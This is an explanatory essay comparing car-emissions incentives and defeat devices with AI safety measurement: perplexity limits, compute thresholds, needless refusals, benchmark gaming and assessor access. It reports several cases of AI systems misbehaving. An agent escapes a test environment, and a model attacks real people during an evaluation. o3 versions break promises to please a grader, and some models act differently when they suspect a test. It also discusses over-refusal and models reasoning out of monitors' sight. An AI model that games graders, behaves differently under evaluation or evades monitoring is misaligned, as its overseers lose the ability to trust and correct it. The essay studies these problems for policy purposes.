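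Malgouyres and colleagues compared monthly sales of these models with sales of electric cars that kept the rebate, over the six months before and after the reform. Sales of the excluded models fell by about 60% relative to the others. The two groups had moved in parallel beforehand, which points to the reform as the cause. Another possible cause is a scheme early in 2024 in which France subsidised about 50,000 cheap leases, at around €13,000 each, because the excluded models did not qualify for those either. But the scheme ended in March, and the excluded models' sales did not recover.

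Most buyers who gave up an excluded car seem to have chosen another electric one. To estimate how many went back to petrol or diesel, Malgouyres and colleagues modelled the market, using American survey answers about people's second-choice cars. In the model, the reform lowered the electric share of new cars by 0.9 percentage points and raised the number of cars with European batteries by about 6,000. Buyers lost €214 million and the state saved €237 million. The extra CO2 from petrol and diesel cars on the road slightly outweighed the CO2 saved in factories.

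These results are preliminary, and they cover only the short term because the model holds factories and suppliers fixed. If carmakers moved production or bought cleaner aluminium to regain the rebate, the savings would grow. But like the NOx limit, the pass mark gave carmakers no reason to improve beyond it.

Malgouyres and colleagues also simulated a version that kept the score but spent the savings on larger rebates for the cars that passed. This version restored the lost electric sales, brought in about 11,000 more European batteries and reduced total CO2, but cost buyers around €4,500 per battery. In their model, France could count factory emissions without slowing the move to electric cars if it did not cut the total subsidy.

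## What rewarding one measure of AI safety could neglect

In November 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed that AI companies agree to limit how capable their systems become. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a system predicts text. The chief science officer of Anthropic, a competitor, replied that perplexity misses much of what makes AI capable and that limiting it would push companies towards a riskier kind of training. CO2 taxes had a similar side effect when they steered car buyers towards diesel.

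### Two tasks and one reward

The standard economic model of this problem comes from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher should also encourage curiosity, but the tests don't measure it, and time spent practising for them leaves less time for anything else.

A small version of the model has a worker who divides effort between tasks A and B. Suppose the worker gets 6 points of satisfaction from each unit of effort on either task, and the strain of working is:

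strain = ½A² + ½B² + ½AB

The last term makes the tasks compete, because effort on A makes each extra unit of B more tiring. The worker adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost as much in strain as it brings in satisfaction and pay:

A + ½B = 6 + reward for A

B + ½A = 6 + reward for B

| Reward per unit of effort | Effort on A | Effort on B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| 3 for A | 8 | 2 |
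| 6 for A | 12 | 0 |
| 3 for A and 3 for B | 6 | 6 |

When the employer rewards only A, it gains two units of A for each unit of B lost. The employer is worse off if a unit of B is worth more than two units of A. If the tasks did not compete, a reward of 3 for A would raise A from 6 to 9 and leave B at 6.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cannot measure B should often reward A only weakly, or pay a fixed wage. Another option is to give the two tasks to different people, so that a strong reward for one doesn't draw effort away from the other.

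### How the diesel case fits

CO2-based car taxes rewarded low CO2 emissions but not low NOx emissions. Inside a diesel engine, reducing one can increase the other. However, most of the damage came from buyers switching from petrol cars to diesels, which emit less CO2 and more NOx, rather than from engineers neglecting NOx. In Linn's simulation, a CO2 tax raised average NOx emissions even when every car emitted exactly its legal limit.

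The model fits less well in another respect, because European law did measure and limit NOx. In the example, the equivalent would be a rule that B must be at least 4. With a reward of 3 for A, the worker would then choose 7 units of A and 4 of B, so the employer would get most of the extra A without losing any B.

But suppose the worker can get an official reading of 4 with only 2 units of real effort on B. The worker then chooses 8 and 2, as if there were no rule, while the records show 4. This is close to what happened with diesels, whose NOx emissions fell in the test but not on the road. The test could therefore mislead a government that, without it, would have known it had no NOx figures.

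### The perplexity proposal

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which learns in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code, and training strengthens the behavior that scored highly.

Perplexity measures only the result of pretraining. For a text of N tokens that the model has not seen before:

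perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × sum of log p]

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the probabilities for two tokens were 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

OpenAI measures log-perplexity on its internal source code, according to the German outlet KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. It is 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November.

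Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published these figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that companies should use the measure to set shared safety standards. He expects powerful new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He wants companies to agree not to cross a common limit until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

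On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a broader version of the proposal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports two principles: limits on how far AI may exceed human ability can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company must show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each limit. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

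They want the rules to be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and they say this put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. A carmaker that stayed honest while its competitors gamed the CO2 test would similarly have lost profits.

### The case for perplexity

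AI companies have repeatedly had to replace their benchmarks because new models got nearly everything right. Perplexity doesn't stop being useful in the same way, and it summarises a wide range of abilities in one number. Companies can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so they could use it to detect a powerful model before anyone has designed a test for its new abilities.

The measure is also linked to the danger that worries OpenAI. Developers supervise models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning. If so, a lower limit on perplexity would help keep models in the range where this kind of supervision works.

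Anthropic's recent figures also give the proposal some support. From its Fable 5 model in June 2026 to an unreleased model in November, the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 while Anthropic's overall capability score rose from 169.9 to 186.3. Across the seven models in that period, a lower loss nearly always came with a higher score.

### What a limit on perplexity would miss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness, published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool. But he objects to basing a limit on it, because loss does not account for reinforcement learning.

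*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reproduces many of his figures. The capability score in the table is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
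| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that OpenAI made o1 and o3 by adding large amounts of reinforcement learning to pretrained models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining despite being almost three years apart.

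Companies could still improve their models under a limit. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models whose developers publish the trained parameters. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability still rose about half as fast (plausibly 35 to 75% as fast) as it did among the best open models overall. A limit would therefore slow progress by half at most, and by less if it led companies to put more work into reinforcement learning. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over neatly to companies such as OpenAI.

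Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of prediction. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the more accurate model does not always have the lower perplexity. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 90% nine times out of ten and 0.1% the tenth time. Another gives it 60% eight times and 40% twice, when it gives a wrong token a slightly higher probability. The first model is right more often, but its perplexity is 2.2, compared with 1.8 for the second, because perplexity heavily penalises confident mistakes.

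Comparing companies is harder still. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120, the loss per token is 1.0 for a model that splits the passage into 120 tokens and 0.75 for one that splits it into 160. Anthropic would appear much closer to a common limit even if its model predicted text no better. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would fix this, but the companies would also need to use the same text, and OpenAI's source code is private. The choice of formula would affect which company had to stop first, much as the EU's weight formula determined how much French and German carmakers had to pay.

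### How a company could raise its score

A company close to the limit would want its perplexity to look worse than it is. According to 机器之心's account, Kaplan lists several ways to do this without weakening the finished product. A company could change how it adjusts the learning rate at the end of pretraining, train the model partly on a different objective, or let the format of the evaluation text differ from that of the training text.

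None of this would hurt sales much, since customers don't choose a model for its loss. Carmakers could likewise tape over the gaps in a test car with little effect on sales, because no buyer drove that car. But a company that wanted a low score on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about what its product can do.

### Reinforcement learning in place of diesel

Kaplan expects companies that reach a pretraining limit to take smaller, cheaper models and give them much more reinforcement learning. This would resemble the shift to diesel cars, which met the CO2 target but emitted extra NOx that the target did not count. Models given more reinforcement learning could likewise meet the perplexity limit while gaining abilities and risks that it would not measure.

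He means the risk of misalignment, when a model pursues something its developers didn't intend. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever raises the score, so a badly designed task can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that the company believes faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan also compared four Claude models that went through this later training at around the same time. In Anthropic's automated audits, the smallest scored 3.19 for misalignment and the others scored 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, with lower scores meaning less misalignment. The more capable the pretrained model, the better the score. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the model with the best score was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested.

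These figures support the idea that better pretraining makes a model easier to align. They provide little evidence on whether extra reinforcement learning does harm, because they come from comparing pretrained models of different strengths rather than different amounts of reinforcement learning. The evidence that CO2 taxes moved buyers to diesel and raised NOx is much stronger.

Pretraining could also cause a neglected harm if it lets models reason without writing anything down, which would make them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that this is happening but expects the AI systems that monitor other models to improve too. He considers a limit on pretraining alone the greater risk, while Pachocki is more concerned about the loss of monitoring. Nobody has measured the two effects on a common scale. Durrmeyer faced a milder form of this problem in France, where penalising diesels would have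 reduced NOx but raised carbon monoxide.

Companies turned to reinforcement learning in 2024 and 2025 because it worked, without a limit pushing them to, just as drivers turned to diesel before most of the CO2 taxes existed. If companies agreed on a limit in 2027 and reinforcement learning then grew, it would be a mistake to blame the limit for all of the growth.

### Compute thresholds in law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already define the most advanced AI models partly by a single number, a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations used in training. Developers of models above the threshold have extra safety duties. The threshold is easy to state, and a company knows roughly how much computing a training run will need before starting it.

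Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, says most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were below the threshold, many of them far below. They included some of the most capable models in the world at the time. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run, because better algorithms now contribute more to progress than larger runs do. Computing still matters greatly, but companies also use it for experiments and for producing training data.

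SB 53 counts the computing used for reinforcement learning and other later training, but the same amount of computing now produces a much more capable model than it did when legislators chose the threshold. A model can also do better by reasoning for longer when someone uses it, which adds nothing to its training total. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, using 100 times as much computing on each answer has typically raised scores from about 20% to 80%.

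Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. This would cover more of today's models, but it would become outdated in the same way as algorithms improve. Ireland and Norway had a similar problem when they taxed cars by engine size, which was simple to measure but only loosely related to fuel use. They were able to replace it with a CO2 figure, but legislators have no equally good measure of what an AI model can do.

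### Harmful answers and needless refusals

Companies also test how often a model answers harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. The easiest way to improve that score is to make the model refuse more often, but a model that refused everything would be useless even though its score was perfect.

Suppose 10,000 requests include 100 harmful ones and 500 that only sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. One model refuses 90 of the harmful requests and 50 of the ones that only sound harmful. A stricter model refuses 98 and 300. Harmful answers fall from 10 to 2, so a score that counts only harmful answers improves by 80%. That score leaves out needless refusals, which rise from 50 to 300.

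Cui, Chiang and colleagues found this pattern in *OR-Bench*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2025. They collected 80,000 harmless requests that sounded suspicious by having a language model rewrite harmful ones and using other models to filter the results. They then tested 32 models on a difficult subset of these and on truly harmful requests. The models that refused the most harmful requests also tended to refuse the most harmless ones, with a rank correlation of almost 0.9 out of a possible 1.

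The correlation comes from models that are now old, and it does not prove that safety requires needless refusals. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI researchers rewarded answers that were as helpful as possible without being harmful, instead of training a model to decide whether to refuse. A question about a dangerous chemical might then get general safety advice but no recipe. They reported that their models gave fewer harmful answers to ambiguous requests and were also more helpful. This is like rewarding both A and B in the two-task example, which raised effort on each from 4 to 6.

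### Whether one imperfect measure is better than none

Supporters of perplexity can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that companies need some number to agree on. Mowshowitz lists the measure's main flaws but finds it highly useful, at first mainly for comparing models from the same company. He quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing but thinks it is much better than computing power alone.

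The car policies had mixed results. In Reynaert's model, the EU's CO2 target cut real emissions despite the gaming, and France's feebate may have brought a small net gain. Ireland, where many more buyers switched to diesel, ended up worse off by one estimate. Rewarding an imperfect measure did the most damage where switching was easy and nothing effectively limited the harm from switching.

AI companies can easily switch to reinforcement learning because they already use it. That is a good reason not to let perplexity alone determine when a company must stop, but a weaker reason not to use perplexity as an alarm that brings in outside inspectors. Holmström and Milgrom's advice to attach only weak rewards to a partial measure also favors using perplexity as an alarm, because a company has less to gain from distorting a number that triggers an inspection than one that triggers a ban.

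Both companies are asking for more than one measure. Pachocki would base limits on perplexity "and other measurements", and Altman and Brockman would require proof of safeguards. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) would give the first two at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

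With more measures, a harm is less likely to be neglected and grow, but an agreement is harder to reach. Companies would have to decide what happens when perplexity is still safely above the limit but a monitoring test gets worse. If a bad result on any one measure can stop development, each company will argue over the measure on which it does worst. If only a combined score counts, a good result on one measure can hide a bad result on another.

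### Where the comparison with cars is weak

Carmakers lowered CO2 because governments rewarded it, whereas AI companies lower perplexity because it improves their products, and the proposal would hold them back. Tax breaks gave carmakers a reason to exaggerate their progress, but a limit would give AI companies a reason to hide theirs, so inspectors would have to look for understated progress.

Physics and chemistry also explain why a diesel emits less CO2 and more NOx than a petrol car. Anyone with the right equipment can measure both gases in grams, but there is no agreed unit of misalignment. The next training method may change whether pretraining or reinforcement learning carries more risk, so a rule designed around today's trade-off could soon be wrong.

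New AI models replace old ones within months, while a car stays on the road for about 15 years. Companies could therefore correct a bad AI measure faster than governments could undo the diesel boom, provided the harm was still reversible. France could change its rebates after a year of unexpected losses, and an old diesel stops polluting when its owner scraps it. Altman and Brockman want limits because they fear that people could completely lose control of AI, after which nobody could revise the limit.

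## How rewarded AI safety tests could be gamed

In April 2025 Meta entered one version of its Llama 4 model in a popular chatbot ranking and released another. Developers could do the same with a safety test if a good score brought a reward. A model can also learn in training to produce whatever behaviour tests are likely to reward, without anyone designing it to. That is harder to prove or prohibit than Volkswagen's software, because no engineer wrote code for it that investigators could find.

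### A special version for the test

The company LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a ranking of AI models. Users type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model. The score reflects what people like, not safety, but a high rank brings a lot of publicity.

Meta's entry was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". LMArena later said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which Llama 4 gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). When LMArena then ranked the standard version, it came below several older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark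 rankings*.

LMArena's rules did not forbid customised versions, and the model's name included the word "experimental". But Meta did not mention that the results did not apply to the model people could download, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. But LeCun had almost nothing to do with the project, so his account is weaker evidence than an admission from someone who worked on it.

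Meta's Llama 4 entry on LMArena was more like the cars that manufacturers taped up for the coasting test than like Volkswagen's diesels. Volkswagen sold the same software that it submitted for testing, so repeating the official test on a customer's car would not have exposed the cheating. LMArena only had to test the model that Meta had released to find the difference.

### Choosing the best of many scores

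A company can also raise its score by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 versions that Meta tested privately on Chatbot Arena in the month before it released Llama 4.

This inflates the score even if all the versions are equally good, because each result depends partly on which users happen to vote. Suppose chance gives the scores a standard deviation of 5 points. A single version's score will be right on average, but the highest score among 27 identical versions will be about 10 points too high on average.

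Singh and colleagues submitted one model twice without telling LMArena that the two entries were identical. The entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference was within the margin of error. It was, but a developer that can choose between two scores will publish the higher one, even if it is higher only by chance. LMArena puts the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new users vote. It also says that any developer may test several versions. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the ranking and many of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in it.

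New votes correct for luck, but they don't correct for tuning a model to the voters' tastes. LMArena argues that any sizeable gain must come from real improvements. The Llama 4 case gives some reason to doubt this, because formatting and emoticons may win votes without making an answer more useful. Singh and colleagues also trained models on varying amounts of Chatbot Arena data. When the data's share of the training mixture rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but other abilities improved little. LMArena objects that this test has only 500 fixed questions and is judged by an AI, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

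If a regulator or a large customer rewarded high safety scores, a developer could submit an unusually cautious version of its model, or test dozens of versions and report the best score. Singh and colleagues would require LMArena to publish every score and limit each company to about three private versions at a time. Under LMArena's own, milder plan, if a company has tested more than ten versions in parallel, its score will count as provisional until the released model has received 2,000 new votes.

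The EU has a similar safeguard for cars, since member states must now test some that are already on the road. Outsiders can easily check a released AI model that anyone can download, such as Llama 4, but if a model runs only on its developer's computers, they cannot easily confirm that customers get the version that was tested.

### Models that learn to please the grader

Meta decided where to use its test version, so that version did not need to detect a test. A single model could produce the same gap between test and ordinary use if it acted on its predictions of what a test would reward.

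Reinforcement learning could teach a model to do this. A grader, usually an automated program, scores each attempt at a task. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both produce the same results as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, just as diesels with and without a defeat device could produce the same NOx figure in the laboratory.

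Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took partly trained versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a run without safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

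The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both versions broke the promise more often in the first case than in the second, and the difference was much larger in the later version. A model that ignored the grader and followed OpenAI's leaders would have done the opposite. Each figure comes from about 300 attempts, so chance cannot explain the increase between versions.

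Højmark and colleagues tested whether the later model was simply better at absorbing what it read, using harmless preferences about coding style, such as how to write a loop. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users or developers. When the documents gave users and developers conflicting preferences, with no grader involved, the effect changed little during training. The model had therefore become more sensitive to graders in particular.

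The researchers used training to plant beliefs about what a grader prefers, because a model that reads about this preference in its instructions may suspect a trap. In one such case, a model chose what users wanted and said it did so because graders would reward it. An evaluator who saw only the choice would have counted it as good behaviour.

Training a model to cheat makes the problem worse. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 33 percentage points before training that rewarded cheating on tests, and by 86 points afterwards.

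These experiments show that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue a grader's approval against its developers' wishes. They don't show how common this is in products. OpenAI never sold these versions of o3, the beliefs were artificial, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others.

### Why the habit spreads

A grader doesn't have to reward thinking about graders for training to make it more common. It is enough that attempts which involve such thinking tend to score better. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait spreads through a population. In its simplest form:

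change in the trait's share = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

Suppose a model considers the grader in 20% of its attempts. Those attempts score 0.6 points on average, and the others score 0.5. If each round of training reweights the two kinds of attempt in proportion to their average scores, the share in which the model considers the grader rises to 23% after one round and about 61% after ten.

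In a constructed example in the paper, the researchers rewarded actions for their quality and varied how common a separate trait was among good actions. The trait spread when it was positively correlated with reward and declined when the correlation was negative. Training could not increase the trait if no action had it at the start. The equation tracked these changes closely, though a constructed trait is much simpler than a habit of reasoning about graders.

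Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), co-written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a simplified mathematical model. Working out what the grader rewards can help with every kind of task, unlike a trick that suits only one.

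If this is right, one lesson from cars does not carry over easily. European regulators made emissions tests harder to recognise by replacing a fixed driving schedule with unpredictable trips. Varying the tests may help with AI too, but varying the training tasks could strengthen a model's habit of looking for a grader.

### Recognising a test is not cheating on it

A test result can be accurate even when the subject knows it is being tested. A learner driver knows when the examiner is in the car, but may drive just as carefully afterwards. Volkswagen's NOx figures were false because its software changed how the car ran when it recognised the test.

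*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) draws the same distinction for AI, between evaluation awareness, which is recognizing a test, and evaluation invariance, which is behaving the same whether or not the model thinks it is in a test. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may say that it suspects a test but should behave as if the consequences may be real.

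AI models now very commonly recognise tests. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran an alignment evaluation to test whether the model behaved as its developers intended. In 96% of runs, the model considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The model was right, but the figure does not show whether it would have acted differently if it had believed the situation was real.

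Anthropic's own measure comes closer to answering that. An investigator examines the model's internal activity during an automated audit, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal activity links the model's suspicion that it is being tested to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much these choices changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can tell how much to discount a good audit result.

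A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Volkswagen's cars only ran cleaner when their software mistook a road for a laboratory, but an AI model that mistakes the real world for a test could do serious harm because it thinks nobody will get hurt.

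That explanation may be too generous. Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe it is in a simulation.

The most direct way to measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour is to change only what the model believes and compare how it behaves. Højmark and colleagues did this for beliefs about graders, and suggest the same method could work for other tendencies that ordinary tests distort.

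### Whether undesigned behaviour could be a defeat device

In European law, a defeat device is an element of a car's design. A similar rule for AI would be difficult to apply to behaviour that emerged in training. Developers choose the training tasks and the graders, but if a model learns to behave better when there are signs that it is being graded, it is hard to say which element of the design is the defeat device.

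The need to show purpose is also a problem. In the London case, Cockerill held that a defeat device must be meant to do better in the test than outside it. An AI developer could truthfully say that nobody meant its model to do this. Cockerill inferred the purpose of Peugeot-Citroën's device largely from how closely its settings matched the test, and a court could draw the same kind of inference from an AI model's behaviour. The inference would be weaker, though, because engineers chose the settings in the cars, whereas reinforcement learning can match a model's behaviour to a test without anyone wanting it to.

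The EU Court of Justice does not require an intention to do better in the test. Its approach would suit AI better, although the law would still have to define the device so that it covered learned behaviour.

Proof would be difficult under either approach. Contag and colleagues could point to the code that recognised the emissions test, but a language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. Many of the London claims failed because the owners could not isolate the effect of a single software setting. Højmark and colleagues' experiments suggest that this problem can be avoided for AI, because they measured how much a belief changed the model's behaviour without finding where the model stored it.

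A rule based on results rather than intent would avoid much of the difficulty. Europe's on-road NOx limits apply regardless of why a car exceeds them. Lawmakers could likewise limit how far an AI model's behaviour in use may fall short of its behaviour in tests, and require developers to disclose any difference they find. Intent would then matter mainly for punishment. A company that found such a difference and sold the model without disclosing it would be in much the same position as the Volkswagen managers who kept their software secret, even though nobody had designed the difference.

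### Evaluating AI in real use

The closest equivalent to the on-road test is to examine what models do for real users. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on 25 interviews with experts, describes oversight as auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. Until the Volkswagen scandal, European car regulation relied mainly on testing before sale.

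Evaluators who study real use don't have to invent convincing scenarios, but they could miss the most dangerous AI behaviour because it may be very rare. If it occurs in one conversation in a million, a random sample of 100,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of including it. A diesel with poor NOx controls, by contrast, pollutes on almost every trip, which is why the West Virginia team needed only three cars to find a problem. Evaluators also cannot wait for a disaster to find out whether a model would cause one, so they will still need artificial tests.

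Monitoring may also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor as a kind of grader, because a model may try to satisfy it in the same way. Good behaviour under monitoring is therefore mainly evidence of how a model behaves when monitored. Portable exhaust equipment affects a car in this way only if the carmaker has programmed the car to detect it.

### Assessors inside the companies

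The West Virginia team could measure Volkswagen's exhaust but had no access to the company's emails or source code, which had contained evidence of the cheating since 2006. Two AI companies recently gave outside assessors more of this kind of access.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff from the evaluation organisation METR access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

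OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research and two organisations that study the inner workings of AI models, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Both companies have legitimate secrets, and a report that revealed a security weakness could do harm. But a redaction can remove details readers need to judge a finding. Delay matters more for AI than for cars because AI companies replace their models within months. A report held back for three months might describe a model that few people still use. Readers could judge these powers better if every report stated how much the company had removed and how long it had delayed publication.

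Assessors with inside access could still miss things. Volkswagen managers told engineers to destroy a document about the software, and regulators learned the truth only after an employee ignored instructions to hide it. Assessors would depend on staff willing to talk and on records that nobody had deleted.

AI assessors also need the AI company's continued cooperation. Europe's testing companies had little reason to challenge the carmakers who paid them, and an AI assessor could similarly fear losing access. Assessors who work under a voluntary agreement are in a weaker position than the European Commission, which can order recalls, impose fines and test cars without the carmaker's agreement.

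The study of o3 is an encouraging example of cooperation between Apollo Research and OpenAI. Outsiders could not have done it alone because OpenAI had not released the partly trained versions of the model. The two organizations published the results even though they reflected badly on OpenAI's training. But they did so in July 2026, more than a year after OpenAI had released o3, too late for the findings to affect whether it went on sale.
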